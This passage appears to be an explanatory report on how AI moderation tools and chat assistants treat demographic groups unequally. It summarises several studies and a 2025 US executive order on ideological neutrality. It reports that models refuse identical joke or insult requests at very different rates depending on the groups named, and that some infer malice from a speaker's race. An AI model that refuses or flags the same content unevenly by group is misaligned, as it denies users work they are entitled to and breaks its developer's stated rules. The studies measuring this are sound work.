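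The tool gave negative comments about women much higher hate scores than the same comments about men. The difference between the sexes accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in scores, and the rest came from other things, such as the adjective used. Comments about liberals also scored higher than comments about conservatives. Rozado concluded that the tool usually gave the most protection to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but he noted exceptions, including poor people and the elderly, who got little.

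His ranking of nearly 80 group names fits that conclusion only loosely. Disabled people, Black people and gay people were near the top, and Republicans and the wealthy were at the bottom. But white people ranked just above Native Americans and well above Chinese people. A ranking by historical oppression in America would not produce that order. "Blacks" came second and "African Americans" nineteenth, though the names mostly refer to the same people. OpenAI would have had no reason to separate them if it had deliberately ranked groups by power. The tool seems to have learned associations with particular words, and many of those associations happened to match the left's view of who is disadvantaged.

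The test shows that in January 2023 OpenAI's tool treated the same sentence differently depending on the group it was about. The test can't show why, and its formulaic sentences lack the context of real posts. Rozado also charted average scores, which can differ a lot between two groups even if the tool flags nearly all the sentences about both.

### Seven moderation systems compared

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on far more sentences. Two were dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the last was Perspective, a tool from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. The researchers built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 names for groups with "all" or "some", a hateful phrase such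 as "are a plague on society", and in most cases a call to act against the group. They added nearly 380,000 positive and neutral sentences to check for false alarms.

The systems disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation tool gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave them 0.51. The systems' averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for sentences about Christians and from 0.42 to 0.94 for sentences about "woke people". A platform that switches to another supplier's system can therefore change how well it protects Christians, even if its policy stays the same.

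These disagreements were systematic. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten ways of asking each of the four general models to rate the same 1,000 sentences, and each model's ratings barely changed. Each model seems to have its own fairly stable standard, which its developer never wrote down.

| Category | Average hate score across systems |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 |
| Race | 0.79 |
| Gender | 0.77 |
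| Religion | 0.74 |
| Class | 0.58 |
| Education | 0.56 |
| Ideology | 0.56 |

The systems appeared to protect people's sexual orientation much better than their class, partly because the names for groups included slurs, which were unevenly spread among the categories. Five of the eight names under sexual orientation appear to be slurs, as do six of the nine under gender, while the names under education include "college students" and "high school dropouts." The table also compares traits rather than dominant and marginalized groups, so "straight people" and "gay people" both count toward sexual orientation.

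The study also examined how high a score had to be before each system flagged the text. OpenAI's moderation tool appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, whatever the group. If an insult to women scored 0.7 and the same insult to men scored 0.5, a system with a threshold of 0.40 would flag both, but one with a threshold of 0.63 would flag only the insult to women. A uniform threshold can thus hide unequal treatment in the scores themselves. The general models did not have a uniform threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would flag almost any sentence that contained the worst slurs, however low the score they gave it.

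The systems also disagreed sharply about some positive sentences. Mistral's tool gave praise of white nationalists a hate score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. Mistral's tool was apparently reacting to the name of the group, and OpenAI's to the tone of the sentence. The systems' scores also differed by up to 0.96 on sentences that called people "great" but referred to them with a slur for white people.

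### Swap tests of jokes and insults

Assistants need a different kind of test, because they produce text instead of scoring it. For *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 requests for jokes, some friendly and some malicious. One asked for a joke in which a speaker from one group attacks a member of another for being stupid. The researchers filled in the groups from a list of 33 identities, sent 48,400 such requests to five models, and then swapped the speaker and the target.

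Their main measure is the difference between the refusal rates in the two directions:

asymmetry = |R(A → B) − R(B → A)|

R(A → B) is the share of requests refused when A is joking about B. If a model refuses 70 of 80 requests for jokes by a white speaker about a Black target, and 35 of 80 for jokes by a Black speaker about a white target, the asymmetry is about 44 percentage points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model both had an asymmetry of that size for this pair.

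| Pair (model refused less often when the first joked about the second) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white | 16 | 44 | 44 | 34 | 25 |
| Female, male | 33 | 25 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Gay, straight | 45 | 38 | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| Poor, wealthy | 68 | 59 | 61 | 28 | 4 |

The figures are percentage points. These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so a typical pair would differ less. Even so, the models consistently refused more often when the speaker belonged to the more privileged group, which matches the idea of punching up. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had gaps as large as those of the American models, so the policy of a single developer or country is unlikely to be the main cause.

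xAI's Grok 4 was close to symmetric except on race, and its other three gaps in the table were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues included it because they regarded it as less censored. A model that seldom refuses anything cannot have a large gap, so a small gap does not necessarily mean its developers took more care to be fair.

The poor were among the most protected groups in this test, unlike in Rozado's. The models in effect took class into account, even though OpenAI's rule does not list it.

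Swapping the two people changes both the speaker and the target, so the gap alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Kim and colleagues therefore also sent 13,200 requests that named only a target. Naming a blind person or a janitor as the speaker lowered refusals by about 15 points on average, compared with naming no speaker. Naming a white speaker raised DeepSeek's refusals of jokes about Hispanic people by 16 points.

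*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested 800 requests for harmful text, such as an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs, filling in each of 41 groups as the target and naming no other group. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro all complied most often when the target was men or women. Every model except GPT-4o refused requests about transgender people most often. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference between any of the gender groups.

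Yet GPT-4o had a 25-point gap between the sexes in the joke test. The requests differed, but one likely reason is that Kim and colleagues told the model who was speaking. People who ask an assistant for a joke about men usually don't say who they are, so the joke test may overstate the difference that ordinary users would notice.

Khorramrouz and Levy found clearer gaps elsewhere. Among religious groups, all the models protected Jews and Muslims most, and Mexicans were always among the three most protected nationalities. Americans, Canadians, French people, Christians and heterosexuals got less protection. But Taoists got the least of any religious group, although they are a small minority in most countries. The models probably had few examples of attacks on Taoists, so this looks more like an effect of how common such examples are than a judgment about who holds power.

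The same study tested combined groups such as "Mexican men", which had caused Facebook much difficulty. The models generally refused requests about a combined group roughly as often as requests about the more protected of its two traits alone. This is similar to Facebook's revised rule, under which one protected trait was enough to protect a group, although no developer had to write such a rule for the models.

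All these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. They are good evidence that asymmetry was common across companies up to 2025, but they can't show how large it is in the assistants people use now. They also can't show whether the sentence about majority groups in Anthropic's prompt for its website and apps has any effect, because tests run through a developer interface normally bypass that prompt.

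### Which differences are errors?

A model's treatment of different groups can be judged against its developer's own rules. OpenAI forbids insults based on gender without specifying which gender, so a model that writes an insult about men but refuses the same insult about women does not follow the rule. But a hate score is supposed to measure severity, and people who think protection should depend on a group's power consider the insult to women more severe. In their view, unequal scores may be correct, and the symmetric rule needs changing.

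Some of the differences are hard to defend on either view. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave the models jokes that mentioned no group, varying only who told the joke to whom. All five models rated the same joke as more malicious when a white person told it to a Black person than when a Black person told it to a white person. A joke with no reference to race has little to do with subordination, and these models were inferring malice from the speaker's race. A supporter of weighting might reply that any teasing can hurt more when it comes from someone in a more powerful group.

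| Finding | On a symmetric view | On a power-weighted view |
|---|---|---|
| Insults to women score higher than insults to men | Error | Defensible |
| "Blacks" scores far above "African Americans" | Error | Error |
| Insults to white people score above insults to Native Americans | Error | Error |
| Insults to Taoists meet fewer refusals than insults to Christians | Error | Error where Taoists are a vulnerable minority |
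| A joke with no mention of race seems more malicious from a white speaker | Error | Probably an error |

A supporter of weighting therefore also has reason to distrust these models. They often favored marginalized groups, but they did so through word associations, which sometimes led them to protect the wrong people. A developer who wanted a power-asymmetric assistant would do better to write the rule down and test whether the model follows it than to rely on what the model had learned.

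Americans were about six points more willing to remove posts about Black people than posts about white people. For most of the models, the gap in joke refusals was several times as large. Removing posts and refusing jokes are too different to compare closely, but the models may have exaggerated a distinction that most people make only slightly.

### Why either result can look partisan

Rozado and Yphtach Lelkes both objected to inconsistency, but they read similar results in opposite ways. Rozado saw unequal scores as discrimination against men and conservatives, and called the practice "a slippery slope". Lelkes, speaking to the Annenberg School for Communication, worried about communities that the systems leave "far more vulnerable to online hate than others". A conservative reader of Rozado's finding will probably picture an unprotected man, while a progressive reader of Lelkes's will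 probably picture an unprotected minority.

Kim and colleagues criticized the asymmetry, arguing that extra caution toward privileged speakers penalizes people for who they are and that extra latitude for blind people or janitors treats them as inherently weak. The second criticism should trouble supporters of weighting, who see this leniency as fair, because the people who receive it may find it condescending.

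Equal treatment would not end the argument, because each way of achieving it will please some political camps more than others. A developer can close a gap by having the model refuse both jokes or write both. If it refuses both, people who see jokes about men as harmless or even useful will say that the company has ignored the difference in power, and people who dislike content rules will say that it has merely extended its censorship. If it writes both, the company will have to defend a model that writes jokes about women's stupidity on request.

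Users may also expect more neutrality from software than from people. Professor Demartini, whose team published a study of political bias in AI moderation, told the University of Queensland (2026) that people trust AI programs to be "completely neutral". Users are more likely to see a model's removal of "men are scum" as company policy, even if nobody at the company chose it, whereas a Facebook moderator who removed the same post might have been careless or tired.

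### The US executive order on ideological neutrality

The American government has taken a position on part of this dispute through its rules for buying AI. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma.

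The order does not mention hate speech, but one of its complaints is a swap test, about a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for people of other races. The order also counts "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as part of DEI. A vendor would take an obvious risk if its assistant openly allowed insults to white people but refused them for everyone else.

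The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments, which makes it harder to apply to an asymmetry that came from training data. A developer whose model picked up its bias from old datasets could say that the bias was unintentional. That defense would be weaker if the developer had measured the gap and did not correct it.

The order also allows ideological judgments that the user requests or can readily see, and vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt or specification. These provisions could be read to let a company sell the government a power-asymmetric model if it published the rule, though the order separately requires neutrality. The order also presents critical race theory and systemic racism as objectionable concepts, and much of the case for weighting protection by power rests on those ideas. The order is therefore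 not neutral between the two designs, although supporters of symmetry would answer that neutrality means treating every race alike.

The government's budget office issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It restated the neutrality principle without naming DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, resources for users, and a way to report biased output. They may also ask what kinds of output the model's safety filters block, what its system prompt contains, and how it scored on bias tests, such as tests of "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics."

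These optional questions are the ones that would reveal unequal treatment of groups. An agency can learn from an acceptable use policy what the company forbids, and the major written policies are already mostly symmetric. Only paired tests show whether the model behaves accordingly. These tests have the same limits as any swap test, and Vought does not say how large a difference would break the rule.

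The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff to include the two principles in all new orders for language models. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance covers only government purchases, exempts national security systems, and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

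Companies often sell the government much the same models that they offer to the public, so the order could also affect ordinary assistants. A vendor worried about failing a paired test could easily pass by making its model decline jokes about every group. This would reduce the asymmetry that the order was meant to address, but by producing more refusals, and a user who wanted a harmless joke about men would be no better off.
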